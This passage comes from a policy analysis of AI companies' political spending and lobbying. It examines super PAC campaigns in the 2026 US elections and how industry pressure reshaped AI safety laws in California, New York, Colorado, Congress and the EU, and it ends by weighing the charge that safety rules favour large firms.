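| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Told "donors" | Told "constituents" |
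|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior staffer or the member | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. Kalla and Broockman calculated that gaps as large as those in the first two rows would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The size of the effect is less certain because the first row compares 8 of 64 offices with 3 of 127.

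The experiment provides little evidence about what happens after the meeting. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal shares across the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, a later experiment with US municipalities by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, found no evidence that donors got better access. That study used requests for public records, which officials have a legal duty to answer, whereas members of Congress can decline a meeting.

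Super PAC donors give far more than CREDO's members did, and a legislator can easily find out who paid for a helpful advertisement. Such donors probably get at least as much access, but nobody has tested this for AI companies or their investors.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In October 2025, Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target. Think Big spent $118,350 in its first week, as Transformer reported, and about $8 million in all. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. In June 2026, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

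Reports of the spending for Bores range from $13 million to $19 million. The lowest figure, in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, covers Public First alone on election night. Stan and NDTV Profit put that network's spending at $15 million in November. City & State (2026) reports about $18 million, which includes a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $19 million for all the committees that favoured AI safety rules.

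Whichever figure is right, Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future, but he lost. Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI, including endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million of support from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Observers had expected Lasher to win.

The attacks may have helped Bores. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported at the time that he was far from the lead when they began. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports AI safety laws, which gave him a reason to credit the backlash. Public First's advertisements also raised Bores's profile, and the election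 result is not enough to separate their effect from that of the attacks.

Even if the $8 million decided the primary, it changed little about how the district's representative is likely to vote on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the same state law, supports a moratorium on building data centres and promised to pursue similar rules in Congress. The spending could still have benefited Leading the Future by warning other legislators. When he conceded, Bores said powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

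### The November results and misleading win rates

The candidate Leading the Future backed also lost in the competitive November race where it spent the most. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. (Some reports give about $2 million, which counts only American Mission's spending.) American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates, one in Montana and one in North Carolina, and both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

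Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws, won House seats with help from Public First. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The swing toward Democrats, rather than AI money, could explain most of why spending against AI rules seemed to backfire and spending for them seemed to work. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes Democrats doing well across the country. Graham and the two House candidates were Republicans, while Wiener and Rutinel are Democrats. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost.

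Over the whole election cycle, Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. But Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. If, for example, 40 of its candidates would each have had a 95% chance of winning without its spending, and the other eight a 50% chance, about 42 of the 48 would have been expected to win anyway.

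Leading the Future often chose front-runners in primaries too. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that the group was supporting Trump-endorsed favourites in the Republican Senate primaries in Louisiana and Oklahoma. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Comparing the candidates' results with forecasts made before the spending began would be a better way to measure the money's effect.

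Spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to gain access. Both networks' advertisements fit that explanation because they mostly don't mention AI. One advertisement, for example, praised a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon for standing up to drug companies. The candidate learns who helped, even though voters learn nothing from the advertisement about her position on AI.

Reports also differ on how much the networks spent. Stan cites White's count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, which is the group's own figure. Together these come to at least $117 million. The larger total probably includes issue advertising and spending outside congressional races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect.

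### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly signalling to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future was warning that anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target, while Public First was promising to support anyone who led on regulation.

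A threat can be cheap because the network pays for one attack and many legislators see it. If an $8 million campaign led 20 state legislators to each drop an AI bill they would otherwise have introduced, each abandoned bill would have cost the donors $400,000. None of those legislators would appear in spending reports, and few would want to admit why they had changed their minds. Studies that count only the money spent would miss this effect. Kalla and Broockman compare such studies to a police force that judges guns unimportant in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

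Legislators who defy the threat of election spending are easier to identify than those who stay quiet. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill had drawn pressure from the White House, criticised AI super PAC money during his campaign and won a state Senate seat in 2026. Wiener and Rutinel also advanced politically after writing AI laws. Sponsoring AI rules therefore does not always end a career, but we can't tell from these cases how many other legislators were deterred.

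Researchers could compare how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after the attack on Bores, and check whether the number fell most among those facing difficult primaries. Public opinion would complicate the comparison, because it gave the same legislators a growing reason to introduce bills. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites. The number of bills could therefore rise even if the super PACs had discouraged some legislators from introducing them.

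Both sides spent money attacking candidates. By July Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing candidates, a third of its total, while Public First had spent only $98,000, according to Citation Needed. But Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that favours regulation, spent more than $1 million each against a Democratic congressman in California and a Republican candidate in Montana, and both lost. Such spending distorts the law if legislators back away from a good AI bill for fear of Leading the Future, or drop sound objections to a badly written one for fear of Guardrails Alliance.

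### What the winners do next

Neither network has yet met the standard for capture. Leading the Future has publicly called for a federal framework that overrides state laws, and Anthropic has publicly called for governments to check developers' safety claims and be able to block dangerous models. But the candidates bring their own views to office, and it is too early to connect either network's spending to a federal law.

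Some of Leading the Future's beneficiaries have disagreed with it. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the network's position. On the other side, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised to demand federal transparency and technical standards. Foushee already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI, so the promise does not show that the money changed her position.

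Leading the Future may need fewer allies than Public First. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group can therefore block a bill with 41 senators, or use fewer to bargain for a weaker version. Leading the Future's own proposal to override state laws would also need 60 votes there.

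A vote on that proposal would allow a more direct test of influence than the election results. Researchers could compare the votes of members whom Leading the Future supported with those of other members of the same party who had taken similar positions on AI before the spending began. They could make the same comparison for Public First's candidates on a bill to require outside testing.

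## How AI bills changed under industry pressure

Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, and companies' letters about it often become public too, so readers can compare what a company requested with what the final law requires. Lawmakers in California, New York, Colorado and the European Union dropped or postponed duties that companies had opposed. In the US Congress, the industry's main request has failed so far. The evidence that industry pressure caused these changes is stronger in some places than in others. In California, a legislative committee gave its reason in writing, while elsewhere much of the evidence is timing.

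### California's first bill, SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the developer could have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

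OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Google and Meta sent Wiener critical letters, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unattractive for AI development, as ThePrint reported. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

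In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It mainly argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so officials who dictated the contents of a safety protocol might well dictate the wrong things. Anthropic wanted the state to let each developer write its own protocol and to punish lies about it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

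The table tracks six of Anthropic's requests in the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom and in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the proposed state AI regulator | Dropped, but other state bodies got some of its powers | No new regulator |
| Let developers decide what their protocols contain | Mostly | Yes |
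| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Drop the customer checks by cloud computing providers | Checks kept | No checks |
| Protect only employees as whistleblowers | Contractors protected too | Only some employees protected |
| After a catastrophe, consider the protocol's quality when deciding liability | Yes | No such clause |

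There is good evidence that Wiener proposed the 2024 amendments in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's version, and that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The amendments sharply limited the state's power to penalise a careless developer before anyone was hurt, which matters a great deal if the harm would be irreversible. They also reduced the risk that an inexperienced agency would force every developer to adopt the same mistaken precaution. Whether this was capture depends on which effect matters more, and that is disputed.

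Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group had also argued that small developers could build dangerous models. That is a reason to write a broader bill, but the bill Newsom signed a year later imposes its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

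Worry about driving AI companies away fits both decisions better. *It's Round 2 in California* quotes Newsom as saying of the first bill, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." He had also heard objections from fellow Democrats. House Science Committee Democrats list eight members of Congress from California who wrote to him about the bill, and OpenAI cited the delegation's opposition in its letter. Because the bill had so many opponents, it is hard to say whether the companies' lobbying was decisive.

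### SB 53 and the missing audits

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more and that independent third parties assess the risks. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The bill mainly required developers to publish information, and it gave the state no power to stop a model's release.

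At first the legislature made SB 53 stricter. In July an Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits of whether large developers followed their own protocols, and advanced the bill despite renewed industry objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Some commenters had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, so the committee postponed the audit requirement until 2030. It also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, a figure Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal nine days earlier.

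The audit clause lasted seven weeks. Amendments of 5 September removed it and weakened much else:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. They could send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office instead.
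- The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, became a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covered.

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is better evidence of why a bill changed than most legislative histories contain, but it is incomplete because the committee did not say which opponent had asked for any of the cuts. The committee reprinted a letter from trade groups, but the letter dates from after the audits were removed from the bill, so it does not show who wanted them removed.

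Wiener could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees, but no communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's office confirmed that it had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to limit which insiders the law would protect.

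The usual public reasons for narrowing a bill do not explain the removal of the audits very well. Concern for small firms could justify raising the revenue threshold, but not exempting companies above it from audits. The shortage of auditors was a problem in 2025, but the committee had already allowed more than four years for the audit market to grow.

Fear of a second veto is more plausible. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes Jim Steyer, founder of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". That is an advocate's opinion of the governor's motives, and Newsom may simply have disliked the audits. Still, given the committee's explanation, industry opposition probably contributed to the removal of the audits, either directly or by making a veto seem more likely.

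The industry also lost some arguments over SB 53. The trade groups wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited the small Chinese company DeepSeek. The legislature instead gave size more weight by raising the revenue threshold. The groups also failed to get 60 days to correct violations before paying a fine. OpenAI had suggested that developers who joined voluntary federal testing or followed the EU's code of practice should count as compliant. The final law lets the emergency office accept federal rules as a substitute, but only if they are at least as strict.

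Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, while trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*. The Assembly approved the bill 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Anthropic got most of the cuts it requested in 2024, but SB 53 lacks the liability clause the company had offered in return. In an August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 does fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company its main duties cover. A developer can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

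### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it afterwards. These "chapter amendments" can range from technical corrections to major dilutions, as MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. The governor has a lot of bargaining power because the alternative is a veto, and the negotiations are private.

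Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, objected, and legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut, City & State New York (2025) reported.

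Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline and, unlike California's, gives a state regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must pay for this oversight. But the amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

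Sources disagree about when the requirement for outside audits was dropped from the bill, but the legislature probably removed it before Hochul became involved. MultiState places the audits in earlier drafts. The California Assembly committee listed them among the duties in the act New York had passed, but it cited the text of an earlier amendment.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and Leading the Future, the super PAC network that later spent heavily against Bores, lobbied Governor Hochul to align the bill with SB 53. Her proposal closely matches that request. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the final text to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

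Hochul gave a different reason in her approval message, objecting that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). She could also have chosen California's text without any lobbying, since developers would find it cheaper to follow one set of rules than two. Federal pressure is a weaker explanation, although President Trump had been demanding a single federal standard since November. His order against state AI laws cannot have prompted Hochul's rewrite, because he signed it on 11 December, the same day that Axios reported the rewrite.

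Even if Hochul mainly wanted the two states' laws to match, New York still adopted the cuts that California had made to satisfy opponents. A concession that companies win in one state can therefore spread to others for reasons unrelated to lobbying there.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law dealt with discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk. The original act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to assess the systems' impact, run risk-management programmes and take steps to prevent discrimination, according to Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

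The act applied to far more businesses than California's and New York's laws did, because an ordinary employer or bank might use a high-risk system. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, opponents complained about compliance costs, and many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state. Polis shared some of their doubts and, on the day the act became law, invited legislators to revise it, according to LexBlog. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act.

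In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. It argued that the act violated developers' right to free speech by forcing them to build Colorado's preferred views into their products. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and argued that the act required companies to treat people differently by race and sex. According to LawFuel, the federal government had never before tried to strike down a state AI law. On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement with the agreement of Colorado's attorney general, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports.

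The legislature then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1. Polis signed it on 14 May, 17 days after the judge's order. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and gives those people rights to information and other protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). But it drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the original act will never be enforced.

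The privacy group EPIC, which wanted stronger rules, found that the new bill removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The rewrite had begun long before xAI's lawsuit, but the suit and the Justice Department's support for it probably made the legislature move faster.

It is harder to tell whether the lawsuit changed the new law's content. If a draft from before April 2026 already lacked the duty to prevent discrimination, the lawsuit cannot explain why legislators dropped it. If they dropped the duty only after xAI sued, the evidence that the lawsuit influenced them is much stronger. Even then, they may have thought that xAI was right about the constitution, a question no court had ruled on when they acted.

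Polis's own views are another explanation. He had supported a federal ban on state AI laws even though Colorado's attorney general opposed it. His office presented the replacement as a way to keep the state attractive to innovators and entrepreneurs, according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). The lopsided votes also suggest that dissatisfaction with the first act went well beyond xAI.

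### Attempts to override state laws

A federal law that overrode the state laws would help companies more than any single state amendment. In 2024, OpenAI asked for federal rules instead of state ones. Anthropic agreed in principle but doubted that Congress would act in time. Nathan Leamer, director of Leading the Future's non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, went further and supported overriding state laws without creating any federal consumer protections specific to AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

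Congress first considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large budget bill in 2025. Forty state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators opposed it, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025) describes how House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill in November. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

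The White House then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge them in court, which led to the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado. In the same order, he threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered too burdensome. Officials also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

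In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new federal rulemaking agency for AI. *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the technology industry praised the plan, but praise after the announcement does not show who wrote it.

Preemption needed support from Democrats to get 60 votes in the Senate. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) makes this point even though Jung works at TechFreedom, a think tank that has long been sceptical of state technology rules. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a compromise draft. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million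 in revenue would have needed an outside audit every six months.

Outside audits, which California had dropped nine months earlier, were now among the requirements offered in exchange for preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo counted outside audits among the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates supported. Companies that had resisted audits in one state might accept them nationally if the same law removed stricter state rules.

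Labour unions and several advocacy groups still objected. Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO union federation, said states must remain free to protect workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In July, the sponsors split up the draft and put its safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a columnist called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but said it might not fully satisfy either safety advocates or large companies.

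Congress has not passed the bill, and the Democrats' victory in November 2026 changed what it might contain. Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). States could then keep stricter laws, so companies that want one national standard would lose much of the benefit of preemption. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

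### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly regulated particular uses of AI, with strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring. It hardly covered general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. As EU legislators considered adding them, OpenAI argued in a 2022 white paper for EU officials that a model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules with immediate penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising young developers, had argued against strict rules.

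The final act gave the companies part of what they wanted. It does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it imposes binding duties on their developers. Developers who train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations must normally also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher. The three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary, though their attempt may have helped make them lighter.

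The details went into a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Civil society groups objected when the third draft made it optional to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. But the experts kept a requirement, with some exceptions, for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. California dropped its audits at about the same time.

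The separate workshops show that companies had good access to the drafters, but not that they used it to weaken the code. Researchers could test this by comparing the companies' comments on each draft with the changes in the next one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Companies had more success with the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in these rules and those for general-purpose models. The Commission initially refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect the following month. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

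The amendments became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. Alongside these concessions to companies, the package banned some additional uses of AI and expanded the Commission's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

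The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies need these standards to turn the act's general requirements into specific procedures. Their lateness could have justified a delay even if no company had asked for one. The companies sent their letter four months before the proposal, but the standards were already late by then, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the letter or the late standards led to the delay.

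### The four questions applied

The second column of the table states the public-interest standard assumed for each case.

| Case | What the public interest required | What companies asked for | What changed | Evidence that the request caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Checks on dangerous models before they cause harm | Fewer powers for the state, or a veto | Wiener narrowed the bill, then Newsom vetoed it | Strong for the amendments, weak for the veto |
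| SB 53 | Outside checks on developers' safety claims | Fewer duties and lower penalties | Audits removed, maximum fine cut by 90% | Fairly strong, but no link between a named company and the loss of audits |
| RAISE Act | Power to stop unreasonably risky releases | The same rules as California | Release ban removed, fines cut by 90% | Moderate, because Hochul had other reasons to copy California |
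| Colorado | Protection from discriminatory automated decisions | Repeal or narrower duties | General duty to prevent discrimination removed | Moderate for the speed of the rewrite, weak for its content |
| US preemption | An enforceable law covering dangerous models | A federal override of state laws | No federal override | None, because the request has failed so far |
| EU general-purpose models | Binding duties for the riskiest models | Lighter or voluntary rules | Binding duties adopted | Weak for any softening |
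| EU high-risk rules | Safeguards in force while people use the systems | A two-year pause | 16-month delay for stand-alone systems | Weak, because late standards also explain it |

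## The charge that safety rules themselves protect large companies

Many critics believe that strict AI rules help large companies. They accuse the largest developers of calling for licences, audits and thresholds because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. On that view, strict AI laws are a modern form of the entry controls that Stigler described. If strict rules instead hurt large companies, the cuts to AI laws in California, New York and Colorado were wins for them.

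### How a fixed cost favours the larger firm

Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $5 million a year on audits, security staff and lawyers. Two developers each keep 20% of their revenue as profit.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the rule | $4 billion | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 10% |
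| Cost as a share of profit | 0.125% | 50% |

Relative to revenue, the burden is 400 times heavier for the small developer. The large developer could even profit from the rule. It earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales, so it recovers its $5 million if the rule stops $25 million of sales, or 0.125% of its revenue, from going to rivals.

The gap would be smaller if some of the cost grew with the business. For example, a duty to test every new model costs more for a company that releases ten models a year than for one that releases one.

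Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The policy researcher Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers of these models often can't monitor how people use them, and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. A law that required lasting safeguards could therefore rule out open-weight releases even by a company that could easily afford the paperwork.

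### From licensing to the attack on Anthropic

The accusation became prominent in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability, but Congress never created the licences. Altman also said that the rules should not slow down small startups or open-source projects. In October, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its models openly, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying.

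David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic on 14 October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building, as 404 Media reported. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

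Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei also rebutted it, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Amodei noted that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

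Sacks did not identify a clause requested by Anthropic that raised startups' costs. Most of the company's known requests on SB 1047 would have loosened the bill, including dropping the proposed regulator and the customer checks by cloud providers. The charge fits Amodei's later position somewhat better. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 he wanted a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. Axios also observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not.

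### Whom the thresholds exempt

Most of the frontier AI laws limit their main duties to large companies or very large models.

| Rule | Who faces the main duties | What AI companies did |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta criticised or opposed it; Anthropic sought cuts, then leaned in favour |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; trade groups that include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it |
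| RAISE Act | Large developers | OpenAI lobbied to align it with SB 53 |
| EU rules for "systemic" risk | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued against strict rules |
| Colorado's original act | Developers and business users of "high-risk" systems | xAI sued to block it |

SB 53's main duties would not apply to the small developer in the example, which has $50 million in revenue. A company just above the $500 million line would pay 1% of its revenue, which is burdensome but hardly prohibitive. If anything, SB 53 gives startups a cost advantage over Anthropic.

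Thresholds based on computing power protect small firms less reliably than thresholds based on revenue. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that only a handful of models on the market exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $6 million in eight years. SB 53's revenue test mostly prevents this problem, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model.

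The companies' positions also count against the charge. Google, Meta and OpenAI should have welcomed SB 1047 if they expected it to protect them, but the AI Now Institute notes that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill. Ball opposes a central AI regulator, but writes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. This evidence weakens the charge against the industry as a whole more than the charge against Anthropic, which supported SB 53. OpenAI has also moved toward supporting safety rules. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it backed the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would make developers admit outside evaluators.

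Colorado's original act is a better example of a law that would have burdened small firms, because it covered ordinary businesses that used AI, but xAI fought it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine another problem, which can arise when rules cover only the businesses that adapt AI for particular uses. In the model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose technology, and a specialist then adapts it. Weak rules on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. Exempting large developers can therefore reduce public protection while leaving smaller companies with the compliance costs.

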